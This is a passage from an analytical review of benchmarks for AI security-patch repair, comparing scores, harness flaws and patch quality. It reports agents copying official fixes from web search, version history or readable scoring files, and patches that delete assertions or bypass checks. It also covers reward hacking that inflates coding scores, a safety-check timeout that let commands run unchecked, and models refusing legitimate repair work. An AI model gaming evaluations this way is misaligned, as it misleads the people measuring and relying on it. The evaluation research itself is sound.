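The newest models Shen and colleagues tested were GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. For models released since September 2026, the closest equivalent to their tests is Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), whose latest results date from 5 November. It also uses OSS-Fuzz bugs, all newer than those in CyberGym.

In 60 of CyberBench's tasks, an agent must produce a PoC from the source code without any description of the bug. In the other 56, it receives the PoC and the sanitizer report and must repair the program. The patched program has to compile, withstand the PoC and behave like the maintainer's fixed version on inputs the agent never sees. This test is much stricter than SEC-bench's, but a narrow repair can still pass. In OpenSC, a smart-card library, three models passed with a small change to one file, while the maintainer had made a broader change to two other files.

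The headline score combines finding PoCs with repairing bugs, so it is not a repair rate. Meta's Muse Wonder leads with 80.4%, followed by GPT-6 Sol with 78.0%, Gemini 4 Argon with 77.9% and the older GPT-5.6 Sol with 76.3%. The published scores fit a plain average of the two parts, so Muse Wonder must have repaired at least about 61% of the bugs, even if it found every PoC.

Vals AI counts a refusal as a failure, and some models refuse work that looks like hacking. A comparison with a second benchmark, CWE-bench, suggests that counting refusals as failures greatly affects the ranking. CWE-bench, from the company Collinear AI (2026), has 100 repair tasks covering 54 types of weakness, only some of which concern memory. Google DeepMind published the CWE-bench scores below to promote its own Gemini 4 models.

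| Model | CyberBench, both parts | CWE-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 77.9% | 68.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70.4% | 58.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 55.4% | 67.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% | 68.0% |

GPT-6 Astra equals Gemini 4 Argon on CWE-bench but scores little more than half as much on CyberBench, where its runs averaged about four minutes against 19 for Gemini 4 Argon. Refusals probably explain both differences. A model that repaired 46 of the 56 bugs and refused every request for a PoC would get GPT-6 Astra's score of 41.1%, although other combinations give the same result. Claude Opus 5.5 appears twice on the CyberBench list. The second entry, labelled "CVP", scores 74.6% and is presumably a version with fewer restrictions for approved security work. Whether a model refuses the work may therefore matter more than small differences in skill to a team repairing its own software.

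CWE-bench scores have risen fast. When Collinear AI launched the benchmark on 2 September 2026, the best model, Claude Fable 5, solved 47% of the tasks, and 18 tasks were not solved by any model. Google DeepMind now lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 71.0%, though some of the rise could come from differences in how the two companies ran the tests. On a second version of the benchmark, Google DeepMind lists Gemini 4 Neon at 70.7%, Claude Opus 5.5 at 67.1% and GPT-6.2 Sol at 66.0%.

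Collinear AI altered its tasks so that the published fix alone would not solve them. In one task, a program failed to cancel access tokens properly, and the company had added another route to the same failure. Three of four leading agents fixed the publicly described routes but missed the added one. They may have relied on a remembered fix or stopped looking too early.

Google DeepMind's page also reports that Gemini 4 Neon scored 90.5% on SEC-bench Pro. *SEC-bench Pro* (2026) measures how well agents find bugs in very large projects such as browsers, so a high score is not evidence that an agent can fix the bugs it finds.

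## Experiments on what moves a benchmark score

Two benchmark scores can differ because of the model, the harness, the prompt, the bugs or the rule for accepting a patch, and most published comparisons change several of these at once. Le and colleagues changed one thing at a time. They used the same 112 past bugs throughout (25 in C and C++, 62 in Go and 25 in Rust), taken from 84 open-source projects. In the controlled runs, the open-source agent OpenCode had 30 minutes per bug, no internet access and a copy of the project without its version history. They checked every patch with the PoC, the regression tests and the developer's test.

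Go prevents most memory-safety errors by design, so the 25 C and C++ bugs are the best evidence on memory-safety repair. They come from ten projects, and 13 of them come from just three (libxml2, Exiv2 and wabt). Two of the libxml2 bugs have the same official fix. Le and colleagues also left out projects that take more than half an hour to build and test, which excludes some of the largest codebases.

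### Telling the agent how to build the program

In the first experiment, OpenCode ran Claude Sonnet 4.0 on all 112 bugs twice. One prompt contained the scripts for building the project and running its regression tests. With the other, the agent had to work these out from the source code.

| Bugs | Build instructions | PoC stopped | Regression tests passed | Developer's test passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
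| C/C++ (25) | No | 72.0% | 92.0% | 28.0% |
| C/C++ (25) | Yes | 92.0% | 88.0% | 36.0% |
| Go (62) | No | 72.6% | 100.0% | 40.3% |
| Go (62) | Yes | 69.4% | 100.0% | 41.9% |
| Rust (25) | No | 80.0% | 96.0% | 56.0% |
| Rust (25) | Yes | 84.0% | 100.0% | 56.0% |
| All (112) | No | 74.1% | 97.3% | 41.1% |
| All (112) | Yes | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |

The instructions raised the C and C++ score by 20 points and made little difference elsewhere. Go and Rust each have a standard build command that works on most projects, but C and C++ projects use CMake, Autotools, hand-written makefiles or their own scripts.

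The 20-point gain is a rise of only five bugs, from 18 to 23, and each set-up ran only once. If the instructions made no difference, five changes would still all go in the same direction about one time in 16. In Go, the score fell by two bugs with the instructions, presumably by chance. The C and C++ effect is probably real, because the explanation for it is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

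The patches themselves hardly improved. The number of C and C++ bugs whose patch passed the developer's test rose from seven to nine. With or without instructions, about 61% of the C and C++ patches that stopped the PoC failed the developer's test.

Le and colleagues surveyed 13 benchmarks and datasets and found none that measured the effect of build instructions. SEC-bench, for example, puts build scripts in the agent's working environment but doesn't document what the agent is told about them. Two teams could therefore run the same model on the same bugs and publish quite different scores without either making a mistake. The score with instructions is more realistic for a project that wants to repair its own code, since its developers know how to build it.

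### Showing the agent the crashing input

The second experiment tested whether the agent does better when it can see the PoC. Both prompts included the build instructions.

| Bugs | PoC shown | PoC stopped | Regression tests passed | Developer's test passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go (62) | No | 69.4% | 100.0% | 41.9% |
| Go (62) | Yes, as source code | 95.2% | 98.4% | 48.4% |
| C/C++ (25) | No | 92.0% | 88.0% | 36.0% |
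| C/C++ (25) | Yes, as a file | 92.0% | 92.0% | 36.0% |

A Go PoC is a short program that calls the faulty function, so it shows which function fails and on what arguments. Seeing the PoCs let the agent stop 16 more of them, far more than chance would explain. But only four more patches passed the developer's test, so among patches that stopped the PoC, the share that failed the developer's test rose from 40% to 49%. Because the PoC also decides the score, showing it to the agent makes the score a poorer measure of repair.

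In C and C++, the PoC made no difference to either score. Le and colleagues attribute this to the PoC being a binary file, which shows that some input crashes the program but gives little hint of why. The experiment can't really establish that. The agent had already stopped 23 of the 25 PoCs without seeing them, which left almost no room for improvement, and its bug description included the sanitizer's stack trace. The Go code was also pasted into the prompt, while the C and C++ agent got only a file path. According to the study's own inventory, only ten of the 25 C and C++ PoCs are binary, while ten are text files and five are C source code.

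The developer's-test result is more informative, because 16 of the 25 patches were still failing and adding the PoC didn't reduce the net number of failures. Iranmanesh and colleagues similarly found only a small gain, possibly due to chance, when they gave a single-pass agent a PoC. Testing whether the PoC's form matters would require giving an agent the same bugs twice, once with the PoC as a binary file and once with it as readable code.

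### Newer models

For the third experiment, Le and colleagues kept the build instructions, hid the PoC and changed only the model.

| Model | PoC stopped | Regression tests passed | Developer's test passed | Stopped the PoC but failed the developer's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 38 of 87 (43.7%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 41 of 95 (43.2%) |
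| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 33 of 101 (32.7%) |

The last column is the share of apparently successful patches that fail the stricter test. For Opus 4.7 it is

(90.2 − 60.7) / 90.2 = 0.327

The subtraction works because a patch almost never passes the developer's test while the PoC still crashes the program. Le and colleagues saw this once in 734 outcomes. So about one in three of the Opus 4.7 patches that would pass a PoC-only benchmark fails the developer's test, and the regression tests would have caught few of them.

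Le and colleagues conclude that models are getting better at stopping crashes much faster than at writing patches that satisfy the developers' tests. Their table doesn't support this very well. Between Sonnet 4.0 and Opus 4.7, the number of PoCs stopped rose by 14 and the number of developer's tests passed rose by 19. The conclusion holds only for the percentage reduction in failures, which was 56% for PoCs (from 25 to 11) and 30% for developer's tests (from 63 to 44). Both gains are larger than chance would normally produce, but the drop from 44% to 33% in the table's last column might well be chance.

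All three models come from Anthropic, which has since released stronger ones. Opus is its larger line, so the last step in the table compares model sizes as well as generations. The gap also appears outside Claude. On the harder bugs that Shen and colleagues chose for PatchBench, when Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a patch that stopped the PoC, the patch failed a later check 39% of the time.

An earlier study, *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2026), addresses some of the other weaknesses. It tested PatchAgent and two other repair systems on 209 C and C++ bugs from 20 projects, including codebases of several million lines such as LLVM and V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. Each system ran with both GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 and made five attempts per bug. Of the 2,952 patches that stopped the PoC and passed the regression tests, 1,250 (42.3%)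 failed the developer's test. This failure rate ranged from 32% to 50% across the six combinations of system and model.

The later study shows that the gap wasn't a chance result of testing 25 bugs or of a single run. It isn't independent confirmation, though, because two researchers worked on both studies and all ten of its C and C++ projects also appear in the earlier one.

Yu and colleagues then compared all 1,250 rejected patches with the developers' fixes. They judged that 680 broke the rules for how the software should behave, like the PHP patch that rejects valid calls to `range()`. Another 515 changed a different function than the developers did. The remaining 55 had poor code in the right place. In one LLVM patch, an agent checked for overflow by testing whether the sum of two signed numbers was too small. C++ leaves signed overflow undefined, so the compiler may assume it never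 happens and delete the check.

They also read the 1,702 patches that had passed the developers' tests. About three-quarters were equivalent to the official fix, but 172 (10%) got round a check without removing the cause, for example by allocating a much larger buffer than necessary or deleting a failing assertion. If those are also counted as wrong, about 52% of the patches that passed the usual checks were acceptable.

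### Harnesses that leak answers or lose correct patches

A harness can also distort a score by accident. Le and colleagues describe five incidents from runs of Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and deliberately recreated some of them.

| Flaw in the harness | What happened | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Web search left on | On a bug in the Go package xz, the agent downloaded the official patch and followed it | Too high |
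| Version history left in | On a bug in bluemonday, which cleans HTML, the agent found an earlier commit with the same change and copied it | Too high |
| Evaluation files readable | On a bug in PHP's debugger, the agent found the official patch among the scoring files and reproduced it exactly | Too high |
| Hidden calls to a second model | Every shell command waited about two minutes | Too low |
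| Colliding test files | On the web framework Fiber, the agent wrote a correct patch and edited a test file that the scoring software also had to change | Too low |

Stricter tests don't detect leaked answers, because a copy of the official fix also passes the developer's test. In the xz and bluemonday runs, the patches passed both the PoC and the developer's test. Leaks may therefore make the gap between the two scores look smaller than it is.

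Blocking one way to get the official fix often leaves another open. Even if the operator switches off the search tool, an agent with a shell can download the fix from the command line. In the PHP case, the scoring files also named the official commit, so an agent with web access could have fetched it even without the patch file. To prevent this, the researchers cut the agent off from the network, gave it a copy of the code with only one commit in its history, and kept the scoring files where it couldn't read them.

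Looking through a project's history for a fix can be legitimate. The bluemonday bug report said that an old bug had come back, and a sensible engineer would look up how someone fixed it the first time. This is a good method for real new bugs, and it spoils the measurement only if the benchmark is meant to test whether the agent can work out the fix itself.

The two-minute delays came from a safety feature. Before running each shell command, Claude Code sent a request to a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to check whether the command was safe. The researchers' software had no connection to that model, so each request hung until it timed out, and Claude Code then allowed the command anyway. With a limit of 30 minutes per bug, 15 commands would use up all the time. The agent's transcript didn't show the cause, and the researchers found it only by reading the log of requests to the models. A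 flaw like this affects large projects most, since they take the most commands to explore and test, and an operator could easily mistake it for a weakness of the model.

In the Fiber case, the agent had extended an existing test to cover its fix, as instructed. The official fix changed the same test, and the scoring software recorded a failed patch because it could not apply that change on top of the agent's. Le and colleagues now restore the original test files before adding the developer's test.

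In a complete run, individual flaws affected between about 5% of the bugs (readable evaluation files) and 32% (colliding tests). Not every collision hides a correct patch, but a flaw that affects about a third of the bugs could easily cancel out the 17-point gain in developer's-test passes from Sonnet 4.0 to Opus 4.7.

Evidence from general programming benchmarks suggests that leaks matter more as models improve. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes tests in which the coding-tool company Cursor removed the version history and restricted internet access on SWE-bench Pro. Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. On SWE-bench Multilingual, the same restrictions cut Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 4.6 from 14.8 points to 6.0. Some of the loss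 may come from blocking legitimate uses of the web, such as reading documentation. According to The Decoder, the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in mid-June because some models had copied fixes from the commit history.

Memory-safety benchmarks give agents the same ways to find the official fix. Le and colleagues found that SEC-bench and ARVO both keep the full version history, and that SEC-bench lets agents reach the internet by default. None of the 13 benchmarks and datasets they surveyed blocked the network completely. Agents may therefore have copied some of the SEC-bench patches that closely match the official fix.

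### Tests that reject valid fixes

Some patches that fail a developer's test may be correct. For one bug in Python, Yu and colleagues show a test that passes bad arguments to a function that used to crash and requires it to raise a `TypeError`. A patch that raised a `ValueError` would also prevent the crash but would fail the test. That is unfair if the agent could not have learned from the surrounding code which error the project expects.

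Audits of general programming benchmarks have found many tests that are too strict. OpenAI examined the 27.6% of SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken because their tests are too strict or too weak, or their instructions are unclear. According to this audit, one reason tests can be too strict for other solutions is that developers write them to check one specific change.

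These rates probably overstate the problem for memory-safety bugs. Many SWE-bench Pro tasks require a new feature, and the tests can depend on details missing from the task description. A memory-safety fix mostly has to preserve the program's existing behaviour, and Yu and colleagues excluded fixes that added or changed features.

Correcting a benchmark can change its results, as happened with CVE-Bench, a small benchmark of Python vulnerabilities. In *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated*, Gatti Pinheiro (2026) tested five models on 20 vulnerabilities, with three different prompts for each. He had planned to use the maintainers' tests, but many of the fixes came without any, so he had Claude Sonnet write tests from the official fixes. He checked that each test failed on the vulnerable code and passed on the fixed code. That check can't reveal whether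 a test would also reject a different, valid fix, and in May 2026 he reported that five of the tests did.

Correcting the tests raised every model's score by 3–7 percentage points, or two to four more passing runs out of 60. The ranking stayed the same, but some differences between OpenAI's and Poolside's models became statistically significant.

Le and colleagues checked their developers' tests in much the same way, by confirming that the official fix passes them, so a few of those tests may have the same fault. Some of the tests used by Yu and colleagues may also be too strict. For 28% of their bugs, up to 30 attempts produced patches that passed the usual checks but none that passed the developer's test. Either every attempt missed the same point, or the test required something the agents couldn't have known. Yu and colleagues sorted all the rejected patches into kinds of mistake and had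 no category for a valid patch that failed an overly strict test. They also counted a patch as having the wrong root cause if it changed a different function from the one the developers changed, although a bug can sometimes be fixed properly in more than one place.

Le and colleagues describe the developer's-test score as a lower bound on patch quality. The score can also be too high, because 10% of the passing patches in the earlier study only bypassed a check. For Opus 4.7, reading the 33 patches that stopped the PoC but failed the developer's test would show how many are valid. Even if half were, about one in six of the model's apparent successes would still be wrong.

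## Tests on bugs the models had not seen

A model can't have memorised the official fix for a bug that was first published after its training ended. The organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) planted new bugs in real programs, and the competing systems together patched 68% of them. Team Atlanta later gave the same bugs to general coding agents, the best of which repaired about 71%. 1Password's study used six real vulnerabilities disclosed in spring 2026, and only 26% of the patches were clean fixes.

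### The rules of the AIxCC final

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran AIxCC from 2023 to 2025. Seven of 42 teams reached the final, where each team's system had about 143 hours to find and repair bugs without human help. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models.

*SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC)* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analysed the competition's final using the organisers' database and the code of all seven systems. The organisers planted 63 scored vulnerabilities, 40 in C and 23 in Java, in projects that ranged from 16,000 to 4.9 million lines of code. They wrote most of the vulnerabilities by hand, modelling them on old bugs. But the surrounding code was public, so a model that remembered the original version might have repaired some bugs by restoring it.

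| Submission | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| A PoC (AIxCC's "proof of vulnerability") | 2 |
| A patch | 6 |
| A verdict on whether a static-analysis warning is right | 1 |
| A bundle linking the findings about one bug | 7, or a deduction if a link is wrong |

The first three lost value over time, down to half at the deadline. The organisers tested each patch by replaying every PoC that any team had submitted for that bug, along with their own, and by running functional tests. This is stricter than replaying a single PoC.

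The organisers also multiplied a team's points on each challenge by

1 − (1 − *r*)⁴

where *r* is the share of its submissions that were accurate. A team with 50% accuracy lost only about 6% of its points. RoboDuck had 63 counted patches, of which 20 were accurate, and its accuracy penalties for all kinds of submission came to 7.2% of its score. The other 43 patches either failed or duplicated a repair. A maintainer who had to sort through them would probably have minded more than the scoring formula did.

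### What the seven systems achieved

According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the teams found 54 of the planted bugs and patched 43. DARPA first said there were 70 planted bugs and later corrected this to 63, so sources give two different sets of percentages.

| Result | Of 70 (withdrawn) | Of 63 (corrected) | Of the 54 found |
|---|---|---|---|
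| 54 bugs found | 77% | 86% | |
| 43 bugs patched | 61% | 68% | 80% |

The 68% is a share of all the planted bugs, although DARPA's announcement describes it as a share of the bugs the teams identified. Both totals combine the work of seven teams. The winner, Team Atlanta's Atlantis, produced 31 accurate patches.

DARPA reports that teams submitted patches in an average of 45 minutes, which probably excludes the time needed to find the bug. Zhang and colleagues found that the average patch arrived 24% of the way through a challenge, or nearly an hour and a half into the six-hour challenges and almost three hours into the 12-hour ones.

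DARPA reports an average cost of $152 per "competition task", but this is not the cost of a repair. Zhang and colleagues list team spending that adds up to about $355,000, or roughly $8,300 for each planted bug patched. Much of that paid for seven systems to do the same work, but even Atlantis spent about $3,300 per accurate patch. Both per-patch figures include the cost of finding the bugs, and the teams had little reason to save money because the organisers and AI companies were paying.

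The systems also found bugs that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, six in C and 12 in Java, and 11 patches, but did not say how many patches were for C. Zhang and colleagues count 25 such bugs, 12 of them patched. Their list provides little evidence about memory-safety repair. Of the 15 Java bugs, 14 made the program run out of memory or overflow its stack, for example through runaway recursion. Of the ten C bugs, only two are listed as buffer overflows, one in curl and one in Wireshark, a network analyser.

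A team's final score reflects whether its system kept running as much as how well it repaired bugs. Buttercup and RoboDuck, which came second and third, both stopped working partway through the final. Large codebases also caused problems. Wireshark's 47 test programs took up 455 MB each, enough to fill some systems' disks. Atlantis allowed 30 minutes per bug, and compiling Wireshark used up most of that time for one bug that a component of Atlantis could repair in the laboratory.

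### Wrong patches that passed every check

To judge how hard the planted bugs were, Zhang and colleagues gave them to two simpler agents, Claude Code and a small repair agent called MultiRetrieval, both running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each agent received the PoC and the sanitizer report and ran three times per bug. Two reviewers then read the patches that had passed the build, the PoC replay and the functional tests.

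| Agent | Bugs with a passing patch, of 63 | Bugs with a correct patch | Bugs with only wrong patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53 | 33 | 20 (37.7% of 53) |
| MultiRetrieval | 57 | 31 | 26 (45.6% of 57) |

The PatchBench paper by Shen and colleagues cites this study as finding that 16% to 38% of patches that passed every check were wrong. The 38% is Claude Code's result. The 16% probably comes from Atlantis, whose patches were 83.8% accurate, but the competition could also count a patch as inaccurate because it failed to compile, failed to stop the PoC, or repeated another repair. Atlantis's six inaccurate patches may therefore include none that passed every check. For the same reason, the competition's accuracy rates can't show that its systems wrote fewer wrong patches that passed every check than Claude Code did.

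Some patches broke valid behaviour, and others were incomplete. In the image library libavif, the colour of a pixel depends partly on its neighbours, and one patch stopped the crash but gave the edges of the picture the wrong colours. In systemd, which manages services on most Linux machines, an agent fixed a double free by deleting a call that frees memory, which created a memory leak. The build process for Mongoose, a networking library, merges its source files into one large file. The sanitizer reports named the original files, so the agents fixed those and missed the merged copy.

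The two agents together repaired 36 of the 63 bugs. Many of these needed only a standard fix, such as a bounds check, and a few were artificial backdoors, marked with the word "flag", that an agent could simply delete. The competing teams patched 16 bugs that neither agent had repaired correctly, and missed nine that at least one agent had. In total, 52 of the 63 bugs had an accepted patch from at least one agent or team, although the teams' patches did not have to pass the same human review.

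### The same bugs with 2026 agents

In February 2026, Team Atlanta tested ten combinations of agent and model on the 63 planted bugs. The agents were Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and GitHub's Copilot, and the models were two versions each of Claude Opus and GPT Codex, plus Gemini 3 Pro. Each agent received the PoC and the crash log, and had three attempts to write a patch that passed the automatic checks. Team members then read the patches, and a second person checked 456 of the 630.

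The weakest combination repaired about 36 bugs (57%) and the best about 45 (71%). Among patches that passed the automatic checks, the share that was correct ranged from about 60% to 80%. Each combination ran only once, so differences of a few bugs could be due to chance.

Team Atlanta compares these results with the 33 bugs that Claude Code repaired in 2025. The comparison probably understates the progress, because the older agent got credit for a bug if any of its three full runs succeeded. The improvement came almost entirely from more of the patches that passed the automatic checks being correct. If the best agent's 45 correct patches were 80% of those that passed, it passed the checks on about 56 bugs, only three more than Claude Code did in 2025, so most of the improvement would not have shown up without human review.

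The reviewers found 145 wrong patches that had passed every check. Some had more than one fault, so the counts below add up to more than 145.

| Fault | Patches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Changed or broke normal behaviour | 55 | A correct null check, followed by an early return that skips later work |
| Treated the symptom | 38 | A larger buffer in place of a corrected size calculation |
| Guard too weak or missing | 28 | A size limit that still permits huge allocations |
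| Wrong function or data type | 15 | Trusting a packet length that the attacker supplies |
| Wrong kind of defence | 15 | Permitting some remote lookups in Log4j2 when the fix should disable them all |
| Reviewers disagreed | 4 | A reasonable but imperfect patch |

All 145 wrong patches were for 34 of the bugs, so on average about four of the ten combinations produced a wrong patch for each of those bugs. Agents therefore often fail on the same bugs, which limits how much a second agent's opinion can help.

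Combining agents helped somewhat. Team Atlanta collected the patches that several agents had written for the same bug and asked Copilot with GPT-5.3 Codex to choose the best one. Copilot was told only that the patches had passed the automatic tests. Its choices were consistently at least as good as the patches from the best single agent in the group. This is a demanding comparison because a project wouldn't know in advance which agent would be best. Groups of three agents gave the best average result, and adding more raised the cost without reliably improving the outcome. Seeing patches side by side may make it easier to spot a needlessly roundabout fix or a superficial guard.

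### 1Password's FLAWED study

In August 2026, 1Password's research group published a much less favourable result in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*. The acronym refers to patches that look like fixes but contain defects. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested Codex with ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious vulnerabilities disclosed between 26 March and 12 May 2026. The official fix for each one involved several files, functions or code paths.

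Each model worked under three set-ups: writing a patch in one go, improving it with the help of a validator, or exploring freely. The researchers used nine prompts for each vulnerability and ran every combination of prompt and set-up 20 times, which produced 540 patches per model for each vulnerability and 6,480 in all. They excluded 400 attempts in which the model appeared to have looked for the official fix, leaving 6,080.

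A revised summary, 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), gives these results:

| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the vulnerability and kept the program's behaviour intact | 26.0% |
| Fixed it but wrongly changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left it open, added a new vulnerability, or both | 53.9% |

The first two rows add up to 46.1%. Some accounts say that 47% of the patches worked, probably because they also count the few that closed the original vulnerability but opened a new one. Headlines such as *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026), a podcast interview with one of the researchers, come from the last row. A patch that closes the vulnerability but rejects valid input counts as working in the 47% figure and as a failure in the 26% figure.

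1Password also publicises a figure of 17%. More than a third of the patches in the first two rows were fragile, meaning they blocked the route to the dangerous code but left that code in place. In Spring AI, for example, many patches escaped certain characters before they reached an unsafe expression evaluator, when the proper fix was to replace the evaluator. Removing a third of the 26.0% as fragile leaves about 17% of all patches. eSecurityPlanet's *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time* quotes Hoodlet as saying 17% "of the Scenario 1 patches". That would mean 17% of the clean fixes, which doesn't fit the other numbers.

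Only three of the six vulnerabilities are in native code (C and C++), where memory-safety repair is mostly needed. They are Copy Fail, a privilege escalation in the Linux kernel; a use-after-free in Chrome; and a remotely exploitable bug in the mail server Exim. The other three are in the Java projects Spring AI and ActiveMQ and in Google's command-line agent Gemini CLI. The 26.0% is an average over all six, and 1Password notes that the rates varied considerably between them. About half the patches were for native code, so judging by the average alone, the native-code rate could be anywhere from zero to about 52%.

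The study is also smaller than its number of patches suggests, because it covers only six bugs. Twenty attempts with the same prompt give a good estimate of how a model handles one bug, but not of how it would handle others. Replacing one of the six bugs could change the average by as much as 17 percentage points.

### The misleading prompts

Some of the nine prompts deliberately gave the model a wrong cause or a wrong idea for the fix. With these, 15% of patches were clean fixes. With carefully checked, correct guidance the rate was 31%. The three rates fit together if about a third of the prompts were misleading:

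(2/3 × 31%) + (1/3 × 15%) ≈ 26%

Testing models with deliberately misleading prompts is fair, because real bug reports often contain a wrong diagnosis. But the headline rate shouldn't include these tests, because it then depends on how many misleading prompts the researchers chose to write. Excluding them raises the rate by only five points, so they aren't the main reason for the low score.

flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, a very hostile blog post that cites details from the August paper, gives a higher fix rate of 65.0% with correct guidance, and 15.2% with wrong guidance. The 65.0% can't be the clean-fix rate for all the accurate prompts, because the overall rate would then be about 48%. It may cover only some of those prompts, or include patches that changed other behaviour.

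Trail of Bits published a reply in September, *1Password's AI patching benchmark is misleading*. Wheeler summarises its objections in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation. Besides the wrong guidance, some prompts forbade the agent to run tests, and the models ran at their default reasoning settings instead of the highest. Trail of Bits also calculated that 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) blocked the exploit supplied with the task, but acknowledged that this measure of repair is far too generous.

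1Password has since responded that it wanted to model constraints developers plausibly work under, and that these may have limited what the agents could produce. Forbidding tests is the more serious of the two problems because it deprives the agent of feedback. Rerunning the study with accurate prompts, testing allowed and high reasoning effort would show how much these limits mattered.

### How the models graded the patches

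Both models graded every patch, and the one that had written it started afresh. The researchers averaged the two grades and used disagreements to select cases for human review. This reduces a model's bias towards its own work, but not mistakes that both models make.

According to flyingpenguin, the paper reports that the automatic grades matched the researchers' own in 65.9% of the cases the researchers reviewed. The graders chose from five categories, and some disagreements would have been between two kinds of failure, so the figure doesn't mean that a third of the clean fixes were wrong.

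Both errors that the researchers traced were in native code. The kernel developers' first fix for Copy Fail contained an off-by-one error, which they corrected one commit later, but the graders' reference was the faulty version. Of 783 patches from the two models, 248 (32%) had the same error, and the graders caught it in 24. Counting the other 224 correctly could lower the overall clean-fix rate by up to 3.7 points and would raise the share of patches that added a vulnerability from 4.5% to about 8%.

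In Chrome, around 40% of the patches that used the right general design moved the use-after-free into a callback, a function that runs later, instead of removing it. The graders accepted many of these as clean.

flyingpenguin treats these errors as proof that the study is false, but both of them made the agents look better than they were. Correcting them would push the 26.0% down. Errors in the other direction may exist too, and finding them would require people to grade a random sample. 1Password has published all 6,480 patches, so anyone with enough knowledge of the three native programs could do this.

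Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, objects that the paper claims there is very little earlier work and doesn't cite Meta's AutoPatchBench. Hussain also points out that all three researchers came to 1Password from Trail of Bits, the firm whose patches they criticise. Hussain is a former Trail of Bits employee too. These connections are a reason to rely more on the released patches than on either side's description of them.

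### Two patches from Patch the Planet

Mierczuk and colleagues also used their tool to criticise two patches from Patch the Planet, an OpenAI initiative in which Trail of Bits engineers use AI to repair open-source projects. In one case, according to flyingpenguin, the maintainers of the web server freenginx released their own fix instead of the one from Trail of Bits, and their fix contained a bug that let a client trigger a crash.

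Two patches picked by critics can't show how often the initiative's repairs are wrong. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) counted 37 merged patches by June. The case is more useful as evidence about human developers, since the FLAWED study has no human comparison. In both Linux and freenginx, the maintainers' own first fix was faulty. Two cases are too few to estimate an error rate, but they suggest that human developers would also have scored well below 100% on bugs this difficult.

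### Why the three results differ

| | AIxCC final | Team Atlanta | FLAWED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs | 63 planted | The same 63 | Six real ones with complex fixes |
| Starting point | The system had to find the bug | PoC and crash log | A description, sometimes wrong |
| What the rate counts | Bugs patched by any of seven teams | Bugs repaired by one agent | Individual patches |
| Who judged | Automatic tests | People | Two models |
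| Result | 68% | 57–71% | 26% |

The AIxCC and Team Atlanta figures are close partly by coincidence. The seven AIxCC teams had to find the bugs before fixing them, which lowered their score, but their successes were counted together and their patches were checked less strictly, which raised it.

Weaker models can't explain the low FLAWED result, because FLAWED used newer models than the other two tests. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8, the same model used in FLAWED, solved 57% of the tasks in PatchBench, whose bugs were chosen for their difficulty too. The FLAWED agents were also nearly as good at stopping the known attack. Trail of Bits found that 86% of the FLAWED patches it examined stopped the attack, while Team Atlanta's best agent passed the automatic checks on roughly 89% of its bugs.

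About 80% of the passing patches from Team Atlanta's best agent were correct, but probably only about a third of the patches in FLAWED that blocked the exploit were clean fixes. The most likely reason for the gap is the choice of bugs. An agent can often repair a planted bug by changing the code in one place, and a simple agent could fix about half of the planted bugs in 2025. For FLAWED, 1Password selected vulnerabilities that needed changes in several places, and a patch had to close every known route to the bug. An agent that blocks only the route the exploit uses will therefore often succeed on the planted bugs but fail on 1Password's.

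Team Atlanta's 71% is the better guide to how often an early-2026 agent could fix a bug with a PoC and a fairly local cause. A project should expect a much lower rate for bugs that run through several parts of a program, though six bugs are too few to say how much lower.

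## Studies of concurrency and kernel bugs

An input that overflows a buffer will normally do so again on the next run, but one that triggers a data race may not, because the race also depends on how the computer schedules the threads. An agent repairing a race therefore has less evidence for finding the cause and testing the patch.

### Why a race is harder to repair than an overflow

In this invented example, two threads share a network connection:

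```c
/* thread A */
if (s->conn)
    send_data(s->conn);

/* thread B */
free(s->conn);
s->conn = NULL;
```

Thread A uses freed memory if thread B frees the connection after A checks the pointer but before A finishes sending. The same happens if A checks the pointer after B frees the connection but before B clears the pointer. A tempting patch, which has B clear the pointer before freeing the memory, prevents only the second failure, so the crash becomes rarer and a test may well pass. Even a new log message can hide a race by slowing one thread slightly.

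The right fix is probably a lock that A holds from its check until it finishes sending, and that B holds while it frees the connection and clears the pointer. But then B has to wait whenever the network is slow. And if B already holds another lock that `send_data` needs, the threads deadlock, each waiting forever for the other. To avoid this, an agent has to know which locks every caller may hold, which it can't see from these lines.

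### How many clean runs a test needs

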